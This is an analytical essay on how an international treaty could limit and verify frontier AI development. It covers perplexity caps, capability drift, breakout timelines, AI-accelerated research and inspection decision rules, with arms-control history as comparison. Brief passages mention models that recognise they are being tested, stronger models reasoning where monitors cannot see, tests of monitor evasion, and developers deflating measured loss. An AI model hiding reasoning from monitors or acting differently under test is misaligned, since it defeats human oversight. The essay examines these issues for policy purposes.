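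How soon the window is reached depends on the speed of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the faster rate, the unreleased model's successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and cross the window in another month and a half. At the slower rate, crossing the window alone would take 11 months. A measurement error of 0.01 would equal about three weeks of progress at the faster rate.

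#### What blurs the measurement

OpenAI measured these values on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, and it admits the set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the recent acceleration is partly an artefact of the measurement, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubts this but considers it possible.

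Comparing models from different developers is harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.90. If the other uses 1,300, its log-perplexity is 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window.

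As OpenAI staff replied, this problem has a simple remedy. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* multiplies each model's log-perplexity by its token count to recover the total loss, which testers can divide by a common token count. Like the correction for Kazakh rock, this works only if everyone agrees to use it. Davidmanheim objects that other companies should not have to explain why a proposed rule must be adjusted to be fair to them.

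### Kaplan's three objections

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the exchange by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes Kaplan's cases. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

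| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost identical losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Measuring loss would therefore not solve the problem for a treaty that requires an upper bound.

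Developers could also make their loss look worse without hurting sales, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. They could change how training winds down, add other training goals, or let the format of the test data drift away from what the model was trained on. But to look weaker on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity, because confident mistakes raise it sharply. On a test made of two-way choices, a model that picks correctly 90% of the time and is always 99.9% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.69. A model that picks correctly only 70% of the time but is never more than 60% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.63. A treaty that banned models scoring below 0.65 would therefore forbid the less accurate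 model and allow the more accurate one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a more extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would approach infinity on any text containing a Z.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. When Anthropic audited four recent models that had gone through the same later training, those with stronger base models misbehaved less. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested. Stronger base models also carry a risk, because they can do more reasoning without writing it down where monitors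 would see it.

A limit on loss still has some use despite these problems. Larsen and colleagues think the proposal would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing development. They also note that Pachocki names several of the problems in his own post, including progress outside the first stage of training and comparison between companies.

### Why an AI band drifts

A kiloton was the same in 1990 as in 1974, so an action line that negotiators set correctly stayed correct until someone built a better instrument. A log-perplexity of 0.70 will also be the same in ten years, but a model with that score will probably be able to do more, because developers keep finding better ways to train and use models after the first stage of training.

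In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov measured how fast capability rises when perplexity stays the same. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's capability score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for differences in tokens. At a fixed perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so capability at fixed perplexity rose about half as fast (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%). The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text.

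If this carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, and there is good reason to expect faster drift under a cap, because developers who could no longer improve their base models would put more effort into everything else. Log-perplexity changed little between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have permitted most of the company's progress until late 2025.

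As software improves, a fixed limit on computing power also allows more capable models. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's and New York's laws on advanced AI. Some of those models had advanced the frontier.

Even the test ban had a mild version of this problem. The United States kept introducing warheads with yields far above the 150-kiloton limit, such as the 475-kiloton W88, by testing them at reduced yield. The tests stayed within the limit while designers learned to get more out of each one.

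An AI band therefore has to cover two quantities. One is the blur, *e*, which is how far capability can vary among models with the same measured value. The other is the drift, *g*, which is how fast capability rises at that value. If the parties want to keep AI below a capability level *D* and will review the limit every *T* years, they should set it at a measured value that currently corresponds to a capability of no more than

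*D* − *e* − *g* × *T*.

Suppose that *D* is 200 points on the index, the blur is 5 points and the drift is 6.9 points a year. The limit should then correspond to about 188 points today if it is reviewed every year, or about 174 if it is reviewed every three years. But among the four OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3 were 22 points apart at almost the same loss, so the blur may be much larger than 5 points. With a blur of 22, even an annual review would require a limit at about 171, and compliant states would have to give up a great deal to keep that margin.

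### What re-measurement would need

Reviewing the limit would mean remeasuring both the loss of each base model and the capability that developers can get from a given loss.

To measure loss, inspectors would need a large body of text that no developer had trained on, which they would have to keep secret and replace periodically. They would have to report results in a unit that doesn't depend on how a model splits up words, such as loss per character. They would also need a sealed copy of the base model from before reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that developers could move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, so the rules would have to define where pretraining ends, and inspectors would have to see the training process to check.

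The relation between loss and capability is harder to update. Inspectors would have to test finished models, including unreleased ones, using the best setups anyone had found. Kaplan suggests tracking a capability index alongside loss, testing whether models can evade monitoring, and measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to have embedded evaluators check figures like these. A treaty could give that job to its own inspectors.

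But a capability score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. If nobody has yet found the setup that brings out a model's full ability, inspectors will underestimate the drift and set the next limit too high. GPT-6 Astra's ability was similarly underestimated when it was tested with ARC-AGI-3's standard setup. Inspectors could partly correct for this by retesting old models with new methods. If a two-year-old model scores higher than it did at first, the increase shows how much the first test missed.

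The parties would also have to agree in advance on how to change the limit. If every change requires unanimous consent, a state that benefits from the drift can block the correction. The treaty could instead tighten the limit automatically at each review unless the parties agree that the evidence supports a looser one. That would put the burden of proof on whoever wants a looser limit and give every developer a reason to help with the measurements.

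### Who chooses the width

Governments can use better measurements to learn how wide a band of uncertainty is, but they still have to decide how wide a band to accept. The 1963 dispute over inspections was about that decision. Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites. That spring, Khrushchev complained to an American visitor that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three because he believed that number would satisfy President Kennedy. American officials denied having offered it.

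Suppose that 20 events a year looked suspicious, that inspectors chose among them at random and that a visit always exposed a real test. If the Soviet Union had hidden one test among them, three inspections would have had a 15% chance of finding it and seven a 35% chance. If it had hidden five, the chance of finding at least one would have been 60% with three inspections and 92% with seven. Anyone who thought that a single secret test mattered would have found even seven inspections inadequate, while those concerned only about a series of tests could have accepted either number. The governments agreed on neither, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

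The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley draws on, argues that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers about what counts as adequate verification, and politicians choose within that range. Daley's example is decoupling, in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but estimates of how much it could hide depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the work and the consequences of getting caught.

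American officials tried to turn this judgement into a standard. In the 1970s they asked whether verification was "adequate", meaning that they could detect any cheating large enough to threaten the country's security. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification, which was supposed to be stricter. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to the administration, defined this as the ability to detect the other side exceeding the limits in a militarily significant way, in time to respond and deny it the benefit. In practice this was close to the older standard, since both allowed violations too small to matter.

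In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker added the condition that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations, even when none of them poses an immediate risk. This matters because a state can stay inside any band every time and still gain a lot in total. The earlier example of ten tests at 200 kilotons shows why counting and averaging are worth the effort.

Nitze's test is difficult to apply to AI because nobody knows what a significant excess would be. In nuclear testing, a little more yield brought a little more destructive power, and officials could calculate how much. A small improvement in an AI model might make no practical difference, or it might let the model take over most of the research on its successor. Pachocki cannot say what capabilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68. Two governments could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about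 whether a model at 0.69 was a significant violation. They would do better to settle that before either has built such a model, while neither knows which side it will be arguing.

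## Undetected breakout and the value of late discovery

A rule that accepts declarations or tolerates small excesses will sometimes clear a state that is breaking the treaty. The harm depends on how long the violation stays hidden and what other governments can still do once they find it. Before 1991, Iraq hid large weapons programmes for years despite regular inspections. The Soviet Union did the same after 1975, under a treaty that had no inspections.

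### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. They checked a few declared facilities, which occupied little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). The safeguards rested on the assumption that a state seeking a bomb would take the material from its declared stocks. In November 1991 a British minister told Parliament that Iraq had circumvented the safeguards, even though the agency's reports had indicated no significant diversion (Hansard, 1991).

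Iraq had been working on uranium enrichment in secret since the early 1980s. Inspectors who arrived in May 1991, after the Gulf War, noticed that a supposed transformer factory at Tarmiya had far too large an electricity supply. By July Iraq had admitted to three methods of enrichment and to nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported. Documents inspectors seized in September described work on the bomb itself.

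Iraq was close to completing a bomb design in early 1991, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. The head of the programme told inspectors that Iraq had not planned to test a weapon until it had a few of them. A government that waited for a test as its warning would therefore have found out too late to stop Iraq from getting them.

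After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to make one bomb within months, using highly enriched uranium extracted from declared fuel that inspectors were monitoring. Inspectors found all the fuel in place that November and would not normally have returned for about half a year. The IAEA estimates that a state needs one to three weeks to turn fresh fuel of this kind into bomb components, and one to three months if the fuel has been in a reactor. Bombing stopped the work in January 1991, and the agency learned of the programme only in 1995.

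Iraq's secret nuclear work came to light because Iraq started a war and lost. By then the violation had lasted about nine years. One result of the delay was that the coalition went to war without knowing where most of Iraq's nuclear sites were. The US Air Force's survey of the campaign found that the initial target list had two nuclear sites, while inspectors later identified more than 20.

An article in the IAEA's magazine argues that the wider powers inspectors gained in 1997 would have prevented most of the hidden work at Tuwaitha. This is plausible, because inspectors could have entered the other buildings there. But Tarmiya was a separate site, and inspectors would have needed a reason to look there. The article suggests that public sources and other governments could have given them one, but Thorne recalls only press speculation and a little intelligence that governments had kept to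 themselves.

The failure to detect this one violation also made it hard for governments to believe later inspections that found nothing. Clawson (2001), in *Inspections in Iraq*, cited it as evidence that imperfect inspections create a false sense of security, and concluded that Saddam Hussein should have to prove he had no banned weapons. Iraq had almost none by then.

### The Soviet biological programme

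The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, gives no one a right to inspect. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments accepted these terms partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value. The United States had already renounced its own in 1969, so an unverified ban seemed to carry little risk.

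The Soviet government was expanding its programme at the time. It did much of the work through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s, and eventually had tens of thousands of people working on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this believable. Washington suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. In the same years it accused Moscow of supplying a toxic "yellow rain" to its allies in Southeast Asia, which many scientists now think was mostly bee droppings. Chayes (2006) notes in *Security in an Age of Anxiety* that both episodes remained mysteries until relations improved and Soviet information became easier to get. Without that information, outsiders had trouble telling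 the correct accusation from the doubtful one.

The first detailed account came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute and defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, but foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories.

The 14-year delay in discovery left other countries without defences designed for the weapons the Soviet Union was making, which could have been catastrophic in a war. But the Soviet Union did not use the weapons against its rivals, and it collapsed without gaining a lasting advantage from them. The late discovery was still useful because it led to political pressure, visits to some laboratories and Western money for moving scientists into civilian work.

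### Timely warning

Breakout time is how long a state needs to get what a treaty forbids once it starts trying. In nuclear policy, it usually means the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A warning is timely if other states can still prevent the violator from gaining a lasting advantage. American law has used the idea of timely warning since 1978. Officials deciding whether another country may reprocess American-supplied nuclear fuel must consider whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before that country could build a bomb.

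The condition for a timely warning is

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < time from violation to lasting advantage.

A slow decision about a violation does no harm if the violation takes even longer to complete. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The American and Soviet governments argued about it for six years before the Soviets admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never operated.

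Iran's enrichment programme shows how the same procedure can go from adequate to useless. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stocks, which the Obama administration estimated raised breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. Suppose inspectors needed 30 days to detect a breach. The agreement's dispute procedure could take another 35 days, and UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint to the Security Council. These 95 days would leave about 270 for the sanctions or some other response to work.

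In February 2023, after the United States had left the agreement and Iran had exceeded its limits, a senior Pentagon official estimated Iran's breakout time at about 12 days. Even if inspectors had noticed a breach within hours, the 65 days for the dispute and the complaint would have been far too long to stop a breakout.

Breakout time doesn't include the work of turning uranium into a weapon, which is estimated to take from several months to two years. Governments can't count on having all of that time to respond, because Iran could move the uranium to a small, secret workshop. In practice, they may have to act before inspectors lose track of the material.

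### A hypothetical AI breakout

No one has published comparable figures for an AI treaty, so the numbers here are assumptions chosen only to show how the condition works. A state starts a forbidden training run on day 0 and finishes it on day 90. It then spends 180 days using the model for research, which gives it a lasting advantage on day 270. It could train the model in a declared data centre or a hidden one.

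| Assumption | Declared data centre | Hidden data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 45 days | 150 days |
| Time to decide | 30 days | 60 days |
| Time to respond | 30 days | 30 days |
| Total | 105 days | 240 days |

Both totals are under 270 days, so both warnings are timely. But even the response to the declared run comes 15 days after training has finished, when the state already has the model. Daley argues that a system that finds a run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". That claim is too strong for these numbers, since other states would still have 165 days to act before the advantage became lasting, though with fewer options.

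Late discovery is worth less for AI than for uranium, mainly because models can be copied. Once inspectors seize uranium, the state no longer has it, but they can't be sure of having found every copy of a model. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive. Other states can more easily restrict the chips that run it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who suggests that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power on their own models as members of the public can. A state with a stolen or hidden copy but few chips would get much less out of it.

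Inspectors could monitor the chips continuously to stop the declared run before it finishes. If they detected the run in five days instead of 45, the response would be complete on day 65. Daley recommends such monitoring, a fast challenge procedure, and graduated consequences. Agreeing on the consequences in advance would also shorten the time to decide.

A treaty can also make a secret training run take longer by limiting the chips available for it, much as the 2015 nuclear agreement slowed Iran by limiting its centrifuges. Suppose training a forbidden model takes 10^26 FLOP. A state could train it in 29 days with 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 running at 40% of their top speed, but would need about 290 days with 10,000. Inspectors who can rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, but not one of 10,000, still gain many months to find the run. They gain less time as better algorithms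 reduce the computing power a model needs.

The calculation also assumes that the violation begins with a large training run. A state could instead improve a permitted model until it exceeded the limit. Inspectors would have no large run to detect, and even the state might not know exactly when it broke the treaty. To detect this kind of breakout, inspectors would have to keep testing existing models.

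### How fast AI research is moving

The research could take much less than the assumed 180 days if the forbidden model speeds it up. Anthropic's models already seem to be doing this. METR estimated in November that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and the public evidence for that estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

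METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, says that the company has not reached full recursive self-improvement and that reaching it is not inevitable.

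A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers, as Cotra (2026) works out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not take part in the investigation.

Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress has to come from algorithms. Suppose compute used to contribute one unit of growth a year and algorithms two. Doubling the total from three to six requires five units from algorithms, 2.5 times as many as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

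Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so doubling or tripling progress with the same experiments takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the 12 times that staff informally report. If so, AI is already doing a great deal, but very large gains in productivity produce much smaller gains in overall progress.

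In the hypothetical case, speeding up the research after day 90 makes the lasting advantage arrive sooner. The factors below include 1.1 and 2.9, the ends of METR's range, and 1.4, the figure METR gets when it counts models from all developers.

| Speed of research | Lasting advantage | Response to the hidden run (day 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Day 270 | 30 days early |
| 1.1 times | Day 254 | 14 days early |
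| 1.4 times | Day 219 | 21 days late |
| 2 times | Day 180 | 60 days late |
| 2.9 times | Day 152 | 88 days late |

The warning stops being timely at a factor of 1.2, which is inside METR's range. So the best public evidence on pace can't show whether this hypothetical treaty would work, even with every other number fixed.

There are other reasons for caution. METR compared Anthropic with its own past on tasks with clear answers, and it is uncertain whether the results apply to messier work. METR's lower figure for all developers may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't check that finding.

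### Could a lead become permanent?

People who think a single missed violation would be intolerable usually imagine that a state's AI speeds up its research, the faster research produces better AI, and the state's lead over compliant rivals grows every month. The state then uses that lead to stop anyone from catching up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called the result a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely. He thought this more likely if the transition to superintelligence took days or weeks than if it took years, because rivals would have less time to follow.

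The argument depends on both a growing lead and some way of turning it into power over other states. Cotra writes that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But the same model includes two things that slow progress, the need for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and no one knows how much they will slow it. As for power, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use that position to prevent a Soviet bomb. It had few bombs at first, though, and a state with far better AI might have more ways to use its lead and be more willing to use them.

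The opposing view is that advantages in AI spread. Developers publish research, employees change companies and competitors study each other's products. The lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, is a rough measure of how fast this happens. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model on December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, were two to six months behind, so the gap has been fairly stable since 2024.

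The lag between open and closed models varies by skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months for the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for cyberattacks and defence, which a treaty is more likely to cover. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring the gap over many years with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its time.

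A violator's lead would rarely last more than about half a year if a secret breakthrough spread this quickly, but there are several reasons to doubt that it would spread so fast.

The published gaps compare only released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Mowshowitz observes that the recent acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the data include its unreleased models. Rivals can learn much less from a model that a government keeps secret than from a product they can use.

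The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. On Mozilla's figures, the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If closed models progressed twice as fast and the lag didn't change, the ratio would be about 3.

A treaty would slow the spread of the forbidden capability. Open-weight developers catch up because nothing stops them from trying, whereas compliant states would have promised not to build what the violator has. They could catch up only by suspending the limit for themselves, which would restore the balance between rivals but leave more states with the capability. That is a reasonable remedy for someone who fears a rival's dominance, but someone who fears that people will lose control of such AI would think it made matters worse.

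Late discovery would still have some value in most of these cases. If a state had built a forbidden model for cyberattacks, its rivals could patch their most important software, restrict the violator's access to chips and search for other sites hidden in the same way. They would lose these benefits only if the violator could already prevent them from acting.

Suppose a missed breakout has a 5% chance of becoming permanent and doing 1,000 units of harm, and otherwise does 20 units. The expected harm is 50 from the permanent case and 19 from the other, so the unlikely case makes up nearly three quarters of the total. A government can therefore have good reason to pay for faster detection even if it thinks leads in AI will probably erode.

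Extra inspectors, continuous monitoring of large data centres and a smaller allowance of unmonitored chips would all reduce the danger that a violator gains a permanent lead, and an honest state could accept them without proving that it lacks a capability. Treating every state that has not proved its compliance as a violator would not reduce that danger, because an accusation would do little to stop a forbidden model without evidence of where it is.

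## From suspicion to accusation to clearance

An inspecting party that suspects a violation can respond without punishing the state, by asking a question, sending inspectors or adding monitoring. A treaty can require different evidence for each of these steps, because some do far more harm than others to a state that has complied.

### Matching the consequence to the evidence

The threshold for acting on suspicion depends on which responses are available. Suppose sanctions would do 12 units of harm to a compliant state and prevent 108 units of harm from a violator. If nothing milder were available, the inspecting party should impose them if the probability of a violation is above 12/(12 + 108), or 10%.

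If the party could instead monitor the state closely, this would do 1 unit of harm to a compliant state and prevent 99 units of harm from a violator. Monitoring is therefore worthwhile when the probability that the state is violating exceeds 1%. Compared with monitoring, sanctions would prevent only 9 more units of harm from a violator and do 11 more units of harm to a compliant state, so they are worthwhile only above 11/(11 + 9), or 55%.

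In the running example, 5% of states are violators, and an inspection raises an alarm on 60% of violators and 10% of compliant states. One alarm raises the probability of a violation to 24%. If sanctions were the only possible response, that would be enough to trigger them, and about three in four sanctioned states would be innocent. With monitoring available, the alarm should instead lead to closer monitoring and another inspection. This depends on how well monitoring works. If it prevented only 20 units of harm, the threshold for sanctions would fall to about 11%, and one alarm would again be enough to trigger them.

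Asking a state for an explanation is even less burdensome than monitoring it. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state that receives a formal concern has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and the drafters suspect that even five may be too slow for AI. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, it can take the matter to the Executive Council and request a challenge inspection. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

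This is a sensible order, but the council can approve an inspection only by consensus. Since its first members would be the United States and China, each could apparently block inspections of its own sites.

The response should also depend on the type of breach. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft, a retired US State Department official, separates technical or unintended violations, such as late or incorrect data, from those that could alter a military balance. Between them are breaches that matter little in substance but become politically important. Ifft also suggests borrowing from civil lawsuits, where a party can agree to stop doing something without admitting guilt. This would suit a state that discovers its declared model can exceed the limit. A deliberate violator could use the same option, so a treaty might offer it only to states that report the problem before inspectors find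 it.

### How repeated inspections add up

In the example, a violator is six times as likely as a compliant state to trigger an alarm, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by six. A clean result multiplies them by 4/9, because 40% of violators and 90% of compliant states get one. If the inspections are independent, their factors can be multiplied.

| Number of inspections | All raise an alarm | All are clean |
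|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One | 24% | 2.3% |
| Two | 65% | 1.03% |
| Three | 92% | 0.5% |

Two alarms are enough for sanctions at the 55% threshold. Three clean results bring the probability below 1%, where the extra monitoring is no longer worthwhile, so the inspecting party can stop it.

Many compliant states will have mixed results, because each has a 27% chance of at least one false alarm over three inspections. One alarm and three clean results leave the probability of a violation at 2.7%, and it takes five clean results to bring it below 1%.

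A treaty should count every inspection result instead of requiring three clean ones in a row, because a violator has a 31% chance of getting three in a row at some point over ten inspections.

#### When inspections share a blind spot

These figures no longer hold if every inspection misses the same things. Suppose that inspectors always catch five out of nine violators, while the other four use a method that inspectors cannot recognise and so set off alarms at the same 10% rate as compliant states. The first inspection still raises an alarm on 60% of violators, and a clean result still lowers the probability of a violation from 5% to 2.3%. But the first inspection has already caught every violator that inspectors can recognise, so the probability stays at 2.3% however many more clean results follow, and never reaches the 1% threshold for lifting suspicion.

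Alarms can share a cause too. American analysts overestimated the yield of one Soviet nuclear test after another because they applied a formula developed for Nevada rock to tests in Kazakhstan. If a misread chip register produces the same false alarm at every visit, three alarms are no stronger evidence than one, and the probability stays at 24%.

To get the figures in the table, inspectors would need methods that fail for different reasons. They might count chips on one visit, repeat logged computations on another and interview staff on a third. A second team testing a model should bring its own prompts and tools, since rerunning the first team's test would mostly reproduce its mistakes.

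Some officials treat a clean result as a sign of guilt. In openDemocracy's *Hard proof or soft evidence*, written before the invasion of Iraq, the verification researcher Trevor Findlay observed that the inspectors' failure to find a "smoking gun" convinced suspicious people that there was something to find. This reasoning is sound only if violators are more likely than compliant states to get a clean result; otherwise, a clean result is at worst uninformative. Violators could be more likely to get one if they kept tidier records, but anyone who believes this should have to give evidence for it.

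### Who decides

#### The accuser

Under most treaties between two states, each state judges whether the other is complying. Ifft describes the commissions in which American and Soviet officials discussed compliance in secret. Inspectors could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", which made their visits less confrontational and left the judgement to the governments, which also had intelligence from other sources.

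An accuser that cares about the outcome may persist. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines four cases of cheating: Germany after the First World War, the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. Only the radar dispute ended peacefully with the violation corrected, and it was the only purely bilateral one. America's allies doubted that the radar mattered, and Koch and colleagues think the allies would not have pressed the issue for six years. Four cases, all chosen because a state cheated, are too few to establish a rule, and the change of government in Moscow may have mattered more than American persistence.

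Other countries have less reason to believe an accuser that judges its own case, as the United States found in the "yellow rain" affair. In a speech in Berlin on September 13, 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi, to its allies in Southeast Asia (Tucker, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, 2001). The evidence included refugees' accounts of yellow droplets falling from aircraft and a laboratory's analysis of a leaf and stem from Cambodia.

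Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons, provided inspectors to investigate. The United Nations sent experts, but they could not enter Laos or Cambodia and had to rely largely on refugees. Ifft calls the results of their 1982 mission ambiguous. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues then found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen that bees had digested. British and US Army laboratories tested many more samples without finding the toxins, but the United States has never withdrawn the charge.

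An agreed fact-finder could have set rules for collecting samples and sent the samples to several laboratories, mixed with ordinary leaves from the same forests. The ordinary leaves would have shown how often the test gave a false positive, which scientists needed to know to judge the first result. The fact-finder still could not have made Laos open its border.

#### A technical body

An international inspectorate usually has less at stake than the accuser. Ifft thinks that since the Iraq war, most of the world believes respected international bodies more readily than it believes any single country. Small states also depend on these bodies. Ifft asks how Bolivia, for example, could judge technical claims about Iran on its own.

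A state may still refuse to accept a technical body's finding. Iraq agreed to let an international panel of scientists review its biological weapons declarations, but Findlay writes that it rejected the panel's conclusion that they were inconsistent. Governments also withhold intelligence from inspectorates to protect their sources. Ifft suggests that governments use this intelligence to point inspectors towards suspicious sites without explaining how they learned about them.

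Any such body would have to word its findings carefully. Ifft warns that saying a country has the "capability" to make biological weapons sounds like an accusation, even though any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has that capability. Under a treaty that limits capability, saying that a country has it amounts to accusing that country of a violation. Inspectors should therefore report what a model did, with which tools and in how many attempts, and leave out general statements about what a country can do.

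#### A political council

Findlay points out that under the nuclear test ban treaty, scientists would process the data but representatives of the member states would decide whether a violation had occurred. Those representatives can consider intent and decide that a breach is too small to matter, but they may also protect an ally. In 2003 the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council. Ifft wrote about two years later that the Council had taken no action.

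An AI treaty could have a technical body establish the facts and a council choose the consequences. It would then need a rule for when the council deadlocks. Questions and extra monitoring could continue automatically unless the council voted to stop them, while penalties could lapse unless it voted to keep them. An accused state's allies could then block penalties by deadlocking the council, but they couldn't block the questions and monitoring that way.

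### What follows detection

In January 1961 Fred Ikle asked in the title of a *Foreign Affairs* article what comes after detection. He had written the year before that world opinion might turn against the violator and that the injured country might respond politically. It might also restore the military situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further. Roberts (2001) returned to the question and found that governments had since acquired many more political, economic and military tools. He also described a role for the UN Security Council that Ikle had hardly anticipated. But he thought the unresolved cases of the time were serious enough to threaten arms control as a whole.

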